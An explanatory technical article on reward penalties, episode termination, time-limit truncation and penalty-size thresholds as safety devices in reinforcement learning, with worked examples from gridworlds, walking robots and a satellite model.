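# Very large penalties and early episode endings as safety constraints in reinforcement learning

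## The learning setting and the two safety devices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical score, and training shifts its behaviour toward actions that raise the total score over time. Engineers use the method for robots, game players, communication networks and language models. Many of these uses involve an outcome that the designer wants never to happen, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs or a car hitting a pedestrian. Two simple ways to train a program to avoid such an outcome are to give the outcome a very large negative score and to end the attempt as soon as it happens. Designers often do both. Neither device needs anything beyond the ordinary learning set-up, which is much of the reason designers like them and also the source of most of their problems.

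### States, rewards and values

The agent is the program that picks actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and battery level) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent learns by changing its policy, a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each possible action.

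Many tasks divide into episodes, which are separate attempts such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. The environment resets after each episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, the agent's aim is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes under its policy.

Designers often shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. Tasks without a natural end need discounting or something similar, because a reward of 1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity. With discounting, it adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

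A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a good move may pay off only much later. Most methods therefore estimate a value function: the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, under a given policy. Temporal-difference learning builds these estimates out of experience, one step at a time. After each step the learner corrects its estimate V(s) for the state s that the agent has just left:

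V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γ V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has landed in, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the current estimates are 10 for s and 12 for s′, the reward is −1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The reward and the estimate for s′ together give a value of −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8 for s, which is 0.2 below the old estimate. Because α is 0.5, the learner moves the estimate halfway, to 9.9.

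Two consequences of the formula matter for catastrophes. The learner updates its estimates only for states the agent visits. It also updates each estimate using another estimate, so the effect of a bad outcome spreads back to earlier states over repeated visits. Q-learning, a widely used related rule, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and uses the value of the best next action in place of V(s′). When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the standard method, which adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

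### Failure states and irrecoverable states

The designer has to specify what counts as a catastrophe for the learner, usually by naming a set of failure states. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that an engineer can often name these states in advance. Their examples are a robot that collides rapidly with itself or its surroundings, a car on the wrong side of the road, and a patient whose blood glucose spikes.

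The trouble often starts before the failure state, though. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can shed at most 8 metres per second of speed each second. It needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead, the car has not yet hit anybody, but it will, about nine tenths of a second from now, even if the driver brakes at once. Thomas and colleagues use a picture of just this kind to introduce the irrecoverable state: a state that is not itself a failure, but from which every possible sequence of actions ends in one. (Their definition is for environments where each action has one certain result.)

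The engineer can specify the failure states from common sense, but specifying the irrecoverable ones requires knowing how the system moves, such as the car's braking distance. Thomas and colleagues do not require this knowledge. They assume only that failure follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. For the car, the time it takes to brake to a standstill sets that limit.

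Lipton and colleagues use a broader category, "danger states", from which the agent *can* reach a catastrophe within a small number of steps, even if it can also avoid one. A car 30 metres from the pedestrian at the same speed may well be in danger in this sense, but it can still stop. A warning that covers danger states may therefore come in time, while one that covers only irrecoverable states always comes too late for the current episode.

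### The penalty and the early ending

The penalty is the more obvious of the two devices. Cliff walking, a classic teaching exercise, uses it alone. The agent moves around a gridworld, a small board of square cells, and receives −1 for every move. If it steps off the cliff, it receives −100 and returns to the start, but the episode continues.

Other gridworlds end the episode early without adding a penalty. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains software for reinforcement learning research, offers one for studying safe exploration in which the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava. Touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero, so the agent only loses its chance at the goal. The foundation's *Crossing* is a larger version, with rivers of lava that each have a single safe crossing point.

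The other standard case is a simulated robot that can fall over, such as the hopper, a one-legged robot that learns to move forward by jumping. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the episode ends by default when the hopper's height or angle leaves a set range, which usually means that it has fallen. Otherwise, the episode stops after 1,000 steps. A fall is a termination, after which the learner counts no further reward. Reaching the time limit is called a truncation. The limit is imposed from outside the task and the hopper could have gone on hopping, so its last state still has future value.

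The Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* uses both devices at once. A two-legged robot can earn a little over 300 points by walking to the far end of the terrain. If it falls and its body touches the ground, it gets −100 points and the episode ends.

An early ending deters the agent more when the agent has more reward left to gain, and a designer can increase that reward. The standard hopper receives an "alive bonus" for each step on which it stays up, so a fall forfeits all future bonuses. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their version of the task because it would have implicitly encoded the safety goal in the task reward. They penalized the fall explicitly instead. In their analysis, a failure state is absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves it, and the agent receives a penalty of C at every step forever. By the sum given earlier, this is equivalent to a one-off penalty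 of P = C/(1−γ). With their γ of 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step equals a single penalty of 100. In the experiments, the simulated episode ends at the fall, and the learner uses −C/(1−γ) as its estimate of the value of the fallen state.

Researchers now also use the penalty in systems without physical bodies. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a language model for emotional support conversations. When the model classifies a conversation as high-risk, it receives a positive reward for a reply that follows a safety strategy and a fixed penalty for any other reply.

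### A price on failure

With either device, the agent still maximises its expected return. Suppose a policy leads to catastrophe with probability p, and the designer imposes a one-off penalty P for it. Without discounting, the penalty lowers the policy's expected return by p × P, and the agent weighs this loss against whatever it gains by taking the risk, such as a shorter trip. Termination changes the expected return by removing the rewards that would have followed. The loss from a violation may be very large, but both devices are implicit constraints because no rule excludes a policy whose gains outweigh that loss.

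The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) warns against treating a penalty as a prohibition. An agent with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide. The reward it expects elsewhere may outweigh the penalty, or the designer may have set the penalty on the wrong scale. The value function may also be wrong in situations unlike those it has learned from, so the agent acts on a mistaken estimate of the penalty.

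In the emotional support system, the probability of a safe reply in a high-risk conversation tends to 1 as the penalty grows without limit, provided that the model picks each reply with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value and that future values stay bounded. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* uses this limit to motivate the design but states that it is not a worst-case guarantee, because real penalties are finite and the learner tries random replies during training. After training, 90.8% of the high-risk samples showed a positive "safety advantage".

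With an explicit constraint, violations add to a cost that is separate from the reward. The designer sets a budget for that cost, and the agent seeks the highest return among policies that stay within the budget. In an exercise by Bista, one policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer the first policy, but a budget of 8 allows only the second.

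Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that the difference between a constraint and a penalty matters a good deal in deep learning generally. A constraint sets a level that the system must meet, and anyone can check whether it does. With a penalty, developers set only how violations trade off against other goals, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product of training. In the paper's example, a language model that must produce no unsafe responses ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that nobody wrote down or approved. Penalties also make accountability harder, the paper argues, because a team that lowers one relaxes the requirement, yet the change can pass for routine tuning.

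Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Their argument seems right for a stairwell, at least as an account of what the designer has asked for. A designer who picks a penalty of 100 or 1,000 has implicitly accepted some rate of falls, and usually can't say what that rate is.

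### The robot beside the stairwell

A robot that delivers parcels inside a building can illustrate the exchange rate. It receives −1 for every step, including the last, and +20 when it reaches its destination. Rewards are not discounted. An episode ends when the robot arrives, falls down the stairs, or has taken 50 steps.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments from DeepMind, uses a similar scheme throughout: −1 per step to encourage the agent to finish soon, +50 at the goal, no discounting in the task and at most 100 steps. (The learners nonetheless discounted by 0.99 per step to keep the value estimates from diverging.) In one environment, which closely resembles the stairwell, a robot that is not waterproof crosses an island. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The robot also gets a separate reading of its distance from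 the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while it is still learning. The delivery robot has no such signal in addition to its reward.

Two routes lead to the destination. The short one takes 5 steps and passes the top of a staircase. On its last step, the robot arrives with probability 99% and falls down the stairs with probability 1%. The long route takes 15 steps and avoids the stairs, so it carries no risk. The bottom of the stairs is the only failure state. No state on either route is irrecoverable, because the robot can turn back at any point before the short route's last step.

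For now the designer has attached no penalty to the fall. If all goes well, the short route returns −5 + 20 = 15. If the robot falls, it has paid for five steps and delivered nothing, so the return is −5. The expected return is

0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × (−5) = 14.8

The long route returns −15 + 20 = 5 every time.

An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route, even though it will fall about ten times in a thousand deliveries. Each fall loses the 20 points for the delivery, but at a probability of 1% this lowers the expected return by only 0.2 points per trip, while the longer walk would lower it by 10. The reward treats a fall only as a failed delivery. It does not account for harm to the robot, or to somebody on the stairs below, unless the designer adds a penalty, and whether that penalty changes the route depends on its size.

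## What ending an episode does to the value of a state

Ending the episode when the robot falls affects what the agent learns even if the designer adds no penalty, because the learner assigns a value of zero to everything after the ending. Falling is therefore much worse than continuing if the agent would have gone on to earn a lot of reward, but better if it would have gone on to lose points.

### The target after the last step

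After an ordinary step, the learner moves its estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′). After a terminal step there is no future left to estimate, so the target is the reward alone:

y = r + γV(s′) if the episode continues

y = r if the episode terminates

In the earlier example, the target was 9.8 and the estimate for s moved from 10 to 9.9. If the same step had ended the episode, the target would have been the reward of −1 and the estimate would have dropped to 4.5.

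The gap between the two targets is γV(s′), or 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 here. This is the effective penalty of termination, the discounted value of the future rewards that the agent loses. If the designer adds a one-off penalty P on that step, the total is P + γV(s′). The designer doesn't choose the second term directly, because it depends on the other rewards in the task and on how much of them the learner has discovered so far. If the value estimates start near zero, as they often do, the effective penalty is almost zero at first.

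### Termination as an absorbing state

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the Farama Foundation's main software library, describes the usual way to express termination in theory. The agent moves into an absorbing state that gives a reward of zero at every step. The value of this state must satisfy V = 0 + γV. When γ is below 1, the only solution is V = 0, so the target r + γV(s′) becomes r. Dropping the γV(s′) term at termination gives the same target, but the absorbing state shows that the zero is a reward, which a designer can change.

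If the absorbing state instead gives a penalty of C on every step, its value satisfies V = −C + γV, so V = −C/(1−γ). This is equivalent to a single penalty of P = C/(1−γ), the conversion given earlier. The match is exact if the first per-step penalty falls on the step where P would have been applied. If it falls one step later, a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a single penalty of 99 instead of 100. The stairwell example has no discounting, so an endless penalty would have no finite total, but a penalty of C on each of the 45 steps that remain after a fall on step 5 would total 45C.

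The choice between P and C matters when a designer changes the discount factor. A robot that earns 2 points per step forever has a value of 200 at γ = 0.99 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999. An absorbing cost C of 5 per step grows in proportion, from the equivalent of a one-off penalty of 500 to one of 5,000. A one-off penalty P of 500 doesn't change, so it falls from two and a half times the value of the robot's future rewards to a quarter of it. The designer can compare C directly with the reward for a single step, but must compare P with the discounted sum of all future rewards.

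Using the formula directly can also make learning less stable. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained agents to imitate an expert and let the learner work out a reward for the absorbing state too. They found that inserting the discounted sum for that state directly was much less stable than letting the learner build up the value step by step.

With several agents, zero can be the wrong value for the state in which one of them stops. A robot in a team may run out of battery while the others carry on, and its last actions may have helped or harmed them. Cohen, Teng and colleagues call this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The usual remedy keeps the inactive robot in an absorbing state until the whole team has finished, so that the team's later rewards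 count towards the value of the robot's earlier actions.

### Adding a constant to every reward

With γ = 0.99, a walking robot that earns 0.5 points per step and could walk forever has a future worth 50 points. A fall that ends the episode therefore reduces its discounted return by 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 points. Adding the same constant to every reward the robot receives during the episode would change the size of this loss.

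| Constant added | Reward per step | Value of walking on | Effective penalty of termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 150 | 148.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −50 | −49.5 |

Adding 1 to the reward at each step triples the penalty for falling. Subtracting 1 turns the penalty into a gain of 49.5, so the agent may learn to end its episodes on purpose.

*Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) goes through the proof that adding c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every action in every state, so the best action stays the best. This requires adding c to the rewards in the absorbing state too. If the program instead stops the episode there, the absorbing state's value stays at zero while all the others shift, and the designer has unintentionally changed the task.

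Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, because every policy then gains the same amount. In the stairwell, the routes differ in length. The short route has an expected return of 14.8 over 5 steps, and the long route returns 5 over 15 steps. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, which removes the penalty for walking, the short route's return rises to 19.8 and the long route's to 20. The robot now takes the long route, although the stairs are no more dangerous than before and the fall still carries no penalty.

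Suppose instead that every episode lasts the full 50 steps, with the robot waiting in an absorbing state after it arrives or falls, and that it also receives the extra point there. Both returns rise by 50, to 64.8 for the short route and 55 for the other. The gap is still 9.8, so the robot goes back to the short route.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured how much adding a constant to the rewards can harm learning. One task was to keep two linked poles upright on a simulated cart. Kobayashi shifted the rewards to be always positive in one version and always negative in the other. With the value after termination set to zero, as is standard, one learning algorithm scored 5,501 on average with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. A second algorithm's average fell from 8,662 to about 36.

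Kobayashi's remedy deliberately gives the ending a low value, whatever the sign of the rewards. With this change, the two algorithms scored 6,020 and 8,132 when rewards were negative. The method undervalues successful endings as well as failures. Kobayashi accepts this because an agent that undervalues an ending keeps exploring, whereas overvaluing the ending may lead it to settle for failure.

When a program learns the reward from people, the offset may be one that nobody chose, unlike in these experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers learners that fit a function to human choices between pieces of behaviour and then use it as a reward. Adding a constant to the function doesn't change how well it fits the choices, so two functions can fit equally well but differ in whether they make ending the episode desirable. The paper's remedy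 is to include the absorbing state explicitly, with a reward of zero, when fitting the function. It also notes that many researchers give every episode the same length, which avoids the problem.

Imitation learners have a similar weakness, since the form of their learned reward may allow only positive or only negative values. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a test for it. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version, so a good score on only one of them is weak evidence of what the algorithm has learned.

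### Time limits that look like terminations

Most training runs also truncate episodes after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent sees a variety of situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a "common mistake" to treat this truncation as a termination. The learner then uses only the reward r as its target at the time limit, as if the value of the next state were zero.

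The same state may occur in the middle of one episode and at the end of another. The target for its value is r + γV(s′) in the first case and r in the second, and the estimate settles between the two. Suppose a hopper earns 1 point per step and could hop forever, so that its true value is 100 at γ = 0.99. Training stops each episode after 100 steps, and the hopper can't observe the time. If all its steps look alike, each one appears to have a 1% chance of ending the episode. The estimate then settles at the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which is about 50. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at about 91.

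This error makes early endings a weaker deterrent against unsafe behavior. When the hopper really falls, it loses its future reward, but the learner has underestimated that reward by half.

The fix is to keep bootstrapping at the time limit, so that the target includes the estimated value of the last state, as on any other step. The learner uses r alone as the target only when the environment itself ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They tested it in a gridworld with goals worth 50 and 20 points in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of 3 steps. When the learner treated the limit as a termination, the agent always headed for the nearer goal. With the fix, it always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if the limit exists only for training.

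Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped on larger problems. Pardo and colleagues used it to train a hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another gridworld, the agent learned from a stored record of its past steps. Without bootstrapping at the limit, its performance dropped quickly as the record grew, but with it, the record's size made almost no difference. They attribute the drop to old records of time-limit endings, which become misleading because the agent reaches the limit more or less often as its behaviour changes. The method needs a reasonable estimate of the last state's value, so they recommend varying the starting states to let the agent experience enough of the environment.

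The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real termination. The learner then relies on its estimate of the value of a fallen robot, which it can never correct because no episode continues from there. A neural network may well give the fallen robot a value close to that of one about to fall. Kobayashi also tested this variant on the two poles. With positive rewards, the effect depended on the algorithm. The first scored 1,031, against 5,501 with the standard zero, but the second did slightly better than with the zero.

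According to Towers and colleagues, OpenAI Gym, for years the standard library, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them as separate signals, as does *Jaxnasium* (2026), a more recent library. Jaxnasium's environments reset automatically, so the observation that the learner receives after an ending already belongs to the next episode. The library therefore stores the old episode's final observation separately, which lets the learner bootstrap from the right state.

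Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as with a delivery deadline. Treating it as a termination is then correct, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should be able to observe how much time remains. But the agent's condition after the deadline doesn't affect its return. Their time-aware hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish", and it would have fallen if the simulation had run a little longer. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that crosses the finish line on course for a crash. If the finish is a termination, the episode ends before the crash, so the car avoids the penalty for crashing, however large the designer has made it. If the finish is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

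### The penalty inside the walking benchmarks

Simulated walking robots usually receive a survival bonus, the "alive bonus" of the previous section. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the bonus in *Hopper* is 1 point for each step on which the robot is "healthy". In *Humanoid*, which simulates a two-legged robot with a torso and arms, the bonus is 5 points per step, and the episode ends if the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2. The humanoid also receives 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, so it would have to move at 4 metres per second to earn as much from walking as from staying upright.

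Such a bonus is equivalent to a penalty in the absorbing state. Suppose the robot gets 1 extra point for every upright step and zero after a fall. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step, including those in the absorbing state, doesn't change the ranking of policies. Upright steps then earn their original reward, and the fallen state gives a reward of −1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the hopper's bonus is therefore equivalent to a one-off penalty of 100 for falling, and the humanoid's to a penalty of 500.

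Even the bonus for the final step may matter. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the release notes for the current version, reports that earlier versions paid the bonus on unhealthy steps too. By default the episode ends at the first such step, so the hopper received one extra bonus per fall, and the implied penalty was 99 instead of 100. Despite this small difference, the foundation reports faster learning since the correction.

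Designers have good reason to add the alive bonus, because walking tasks often penalize effort, and if these penalties outweigh the other rewards, the robot can get more total reward by ending the episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) calls early termination a "double-edged sword" for this reason and argues that earlier work had not warned enough about combining it with negative rewards. The paper lists an alive bonus and an explicit termination penalty as ways to reduce the danger.

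The bonus makes it harder to test safety methods on these robots, which are standard test cases and appear, by the foundation's estimate, in hundreds or even thousands of papers. If a robot with a new safety method rarely falls, the method may be the reason, or the hidden penalty of 100 or 500 may have been enough to prevent falls. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same difficulty in imitation learning. When the learned reward is always positive, the agent can often solve a walking task just by staying alive, whether or not the reward captures anything about the expert.

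Thomas and colleagues therefore removed the bonus for the hopper, the humanoid and a four-legged robot called the ant. Their comparisons included the same underlying learner with C set to zero, and that learner again with the bonus restored, so a reader can compare the explicit penalty with no added penalty and with the benchmark's usual one. Even with C = 0, the robot has some reason to stay upright, because the task still rewards forward movement and a robot that falls loses the reward it would have received by moving on.

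## How large a penalty must be when outcomes are certain

After removing the survival bonus, Thomas and colleagues had to decide how large the penalty for a fall should be. They derived a value for the penalty C above which an optimal policy never takes an action that leads to failure when a safe action is available. The derivation applies to environments where each action has one certain result.

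### The best failing path and the worst safe one

Suppose the agent is in a state from which it can still avoid failure. It can take a safe action, which lets it keep avoiding failure, or an unsafe one, which makes failure certain within H steps (counting the unsafe action as the first). Every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. Once the agent has failed, it receives a penalty of C at every step forever.

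After the unsafe action, the agent does best if it collects r_max on every step and puts off the failure for as long as possible. Its return is then

[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H] / (1 − γ)

The first term adds up H discounted rewards, and the second adds up the cost from then on. If the agent takes the safe action and stays safe, it receives at least r_min at every step, so its return is at least

r_min / (1 − γ)

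The penalty is large enough if the first return is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and collecting the terms with C gives

C γ^H > r_max − r_min − r_max γ^H

and dividing by γ^H gives the threshold:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this becomes C > 1/γ^H − 1. Dividing C by 1 − γ, as before, converts it into a one-off penalty. The table shows the value this penalty must exceed.

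| Discount factor γ | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 376,000 |

With γ = 0.999, discounting hardly matters over such short periods, so the penalty only has to outweigh the 10 or 100 points that the agent might collect before it fails. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay removes a tenth of the penalty's remaining weight, and after 100 steps only one part in about 37,600 is left. A penalty of 376,000 therefore counts for about 10 points when the agent chooses its action, which is roughly what the agent could collect before failing. The penalty has to be this large almost entirely to offset the discounting. Each extra step before the failure multiplies the required penalty by 1/γ, so the threshold grows exponentially with H.

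The level of the rewards matters as well as their range. If they lie between −1 and 0 instead, the threshold for γ = 0.99 and H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6. This is because an agent that stays safe might lose a point at every step, worth 100 points in total, which it would avoid by failing. At γ = 0.999 the same change raises the threshold from 10.1 to about 1,010, so a more far-sighted agent can need a larger penalty if its everyday rewards are negative.

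The formula requires r_min, r_max and H, and a designer may have to guess all three. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm recalculates C during training from the smallest and largest rewards so far. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the same threshold in a later method and also updates it from observed rewards. Both methods set C too low if the agent has not yet found the largest rewards. The number of steps, H, is harder to estimate from data, and Thomas and colleagues set it to 10, with γ = 0.99. If some failures took 100 steps to arrive, the penalty would be about a sixteenth of what the lemma requires.

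In other respects the threshold is very cautious, since it assumes the highest possible reward for failing and the lowest possible return for staying safe. Suppose the last step of the delivery robot's short route always ended in a fall. Just before that step, the robot has 46 of its 50 steps left and can still turn back. All rewards lie between −1, for an ordinary step, and 19, for a step that completes a delivery. A designer who knew only this range would have to allow for a fatal step that earns 19 and a safe alternative that loses 46, and would set the penalty above 65. But the fatal step actually earns −1, while turning back and taking the long route takes 19 steps and earns 20 points, a return of 1, so the robot would turn back even without a penalty.

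### Penalties as detours

The formula can't be used without discounting, because 1 − γ is then zero, but the penalty is still easy to interpret if every step also has a penalty. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) train agents to reach a goal while avoiding marked regions. They point out that when outcomes are certain, dividing the penalty for entering a region by the penalty for each step gives the largest number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid that region.

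Suppose the designer wants the delivery robot to keep off the landing at the top of the stairs, and for now assume it never falls. The short route crosses the landing and returns 15 − P, where P is the penalty, while the long route returns 5. The robot takes the long route if P is more than 10, the reward lost over the ten extra steps. A penalty of 11 is enough for this trip but not for one where the way round is 30 steps longer. To cover every trip, Leahy and colleagues require the penalty to exceed the length of the longest of all the shortest paths that avoid the marked regions as far as possible. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise notes that the required penalty depends on the size of the environment.

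Penalties grow quickly if the designer wants to rank several bad outcomes, because a single instance of a worse outcome must outweigh the longest possible run of milder ones. Leahy and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by the same factor at each level. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a factor of 50, the penalty is 5 for entering an undesirable region, 250 for entering a forbidden one, and 12,500 for the worst way of ending an episode. They add that smaller factors often work in practice.

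### Why a larger penalty changes nothing more

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. They start from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the system can avoid failure forever. Every state outside it is either a failure state or an irrecoverable state.

The theorem assumes that a system outside the set fails within some fixed number of steps T. Under that assumption, there is a finite threshold for the penalty. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy stays inside the set forever and earns as much reward as any policy that stays inside can. The designer therefore gives up no reward by using a penalty instead of an explicit constraint.

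The proof relies on the fact that the penalty lowers returns only for policies that leave the set. Such a policy must incur the penalty within T steps, so its return falls without limit as the penalty grows. A large enough finite penalty therefore makes even the best state outside the set worth less than the worst state inside it, by enough to outweigh any extra reward from the step that leaves the set.

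If a policy leaves the set at some point, another policy could copy it up to the last safe moment and then stay inside. The two earn the same up to that moment, and the second earns more afterwards, so the first is not optimal. Once no optimal policy leaves the set, raising the penalty further changes only the values outside it.

In discrete time, a sufficient threshold for the one-off penalty is

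P* = [R_out (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_safe)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_out is the highest reward available outside the set, so the first term is the most the agent could collect there. R_unsafe is the highest reward for an unsafe action, and R_safe is the lowest reward for a safe one. V_min is the lowest value of any state inside the set if the agent acts as well as it safely can. Dividing by γ^T again makes up for the delay. Unlike the formula of Thomas and colleagues, this one distinguishes rewards inside the set from rewards outside it.

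A penalty can therefore have the same effect as a constraint for a designer who tolerates no failures, but this doesn't extend to a designer who tolerates a few. In an example by Massiani and colleagues with γ = 0.1, one action is safe and gives no reward, and the other gives a reward of 1 but leads to a penalty one step later. A penalty of 10 makes the two equally good. The agent always fails if the penalty is smaller and never fails if it is larger. If the designer would accept the unsafe action one time in ten, no penalty reliably produces that rate, because at exactly 10 every rate gives the same expected return.

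### The robot on the shelf

Another of their examples shows how the delay before failure increases the penalty needed. A robot drives along a shelf, and if it crosses the edge, it falls for a fixed time and breaks on the floor. The reward deliberately encourages falling: the robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing, and gains 1 point per second while it falls.

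Suppose the robot is at the edge and needs 5 seconds to reach the far end, and a reward's weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each second of delay. After discounting, driving to the far end loses 0.99 points, and falling for one second gains 0.63. The discounted penalty must therefore be at least 1.62 points. Since the penalty arrives a second later, it has to exceed 4.4 points before discounting. If the fall took 5 seconds, the discounted penalty would need to be only a little larger, 1.99 points, but the penalty before discounting would have to exceed 295.

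Reducing the discounting lowers the required penalty only up to a point. For the one-second fall, the threshold drops from about 59 for a robot that discounts very heavily to a minimum of about 4.2. It then rises towards 6 as discounting disappears, because without discounting the robot counts the full 5 points for the drive along the shelf and the full point for the fall.

The designer can instead apply the penalty earlier. If the robot were penalised at the edge instead of on the floor, a penalty of 2 would be enough for either fall. Massiani and colleagues link this to the engineering advice to "fail fast", which here means that where one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) repeat the point in a follow-up paper, *Viability of Future Actions*. If only the failure itself is penalised, the minimum penalty grows exponentially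 with the length of the longest path that a doomed system can take to it, but an earlier signal can reduce that growth.

But the designer has to know when failure becomes unavoidable, which is easier for a shelf than for a braking car. Partial knowledge still helps. A car travelling at 20 metres per second is certain to hit a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, so a designer could apply the penalty there without knowing the exact braking distance.

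### Where the ordinary rewards are

Massiani and colleagues also calculated thresholds for a simplified satellite. Its state is its distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet, and a small thruster can push it in either direction. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Its task is to reach a particular distance and stay there. They tried three ways of rewarding this task, all with γ = 0.6.

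| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point at the target distance with zero speed, otherwise nothing | Any positive amount |
| 1 point whenever the satellite is near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 point at high speed, and a further cost for using the thruster | 136 |

With the first reward, a satellite that can no longer avoid failure never earns anything, because it can't reach the target, from which it could avoid failure forever. Its return is zero without the penalty and negative with it, while a safe satellite's return is at least zero. The penalty is hardly necessary here, since the satellite can reach the target from every state in the viability kernel and so already has a reason to stay safe.

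The second reward also gives positive reward to a satellite that is speeding past the target distance on its way to a crash. The third penalizes a satellite that could still save itself but has to move fast or use its thruster to do so, which makes crashing relatively less bad. Heavy discounting further raises both thresholds. With a penalty of 1 and no other rewards, the least bad unsafe action had a value of only about −0.005.

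A designer can avoid raising the threshold, and may lower it, by giving rewards where the system can still avoid failure and deducting points where it can't. Rewarding doomed states or deducting points in safe ones can raise it. The satellite's designer could repair the second reward by giving it only when the speed is also low. The delivery robot, as with the third reward, loses points in safe states. Its deduction of 1 point per step encourages short trips but may increase the penalty the designer needs.

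This advice has limits because designers rarely know the exact boundary of the viability kernel. A very sparse reward like the first is also hard to learn from, which is why people add intermediate rewards. Even harmless additions may change which safe policy is best for the original task.

### Smooth motion and imperfect learners

Both results require an upper limit on the time between losing control and failing, and many standard models of physical systems don't have one. For example, a pendulum held up by a weak motor falls very slowly if it starts just beyond the angle from which the motor can recover. The closer it starts to that angle, the longer it takes to fall, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every starting angle.

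Massiani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but argue that smooth models are wrong at this boundary. A common model of walking implies that an unavoidable fall can take infinitely many steps, whereas real falls take finitely many. A model that describes honeybees' landings well implies that the bee never touches down, but a real bee's outstretched legs reach the surface. This is a reasonable defence of assuming some limit, but it doesn't establish what the limit is, and the threshold depends on it exponentially.

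The guarantee weakens if the smooth model is taken literally. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies smooth systems with a penalty that increases with distance from the permitted region, up to a cap. As the designer scales the penalty up without limit, the best achievable value approaches that of the problem with a true constraint, but any finite penalty still permits excursions. The difference is partly due to the form of the penalty. Massiani and colleagues penalize every failure by a fixed amount, whereas a penalty that depends on distance and time is very small for a brief, shallow excursion.

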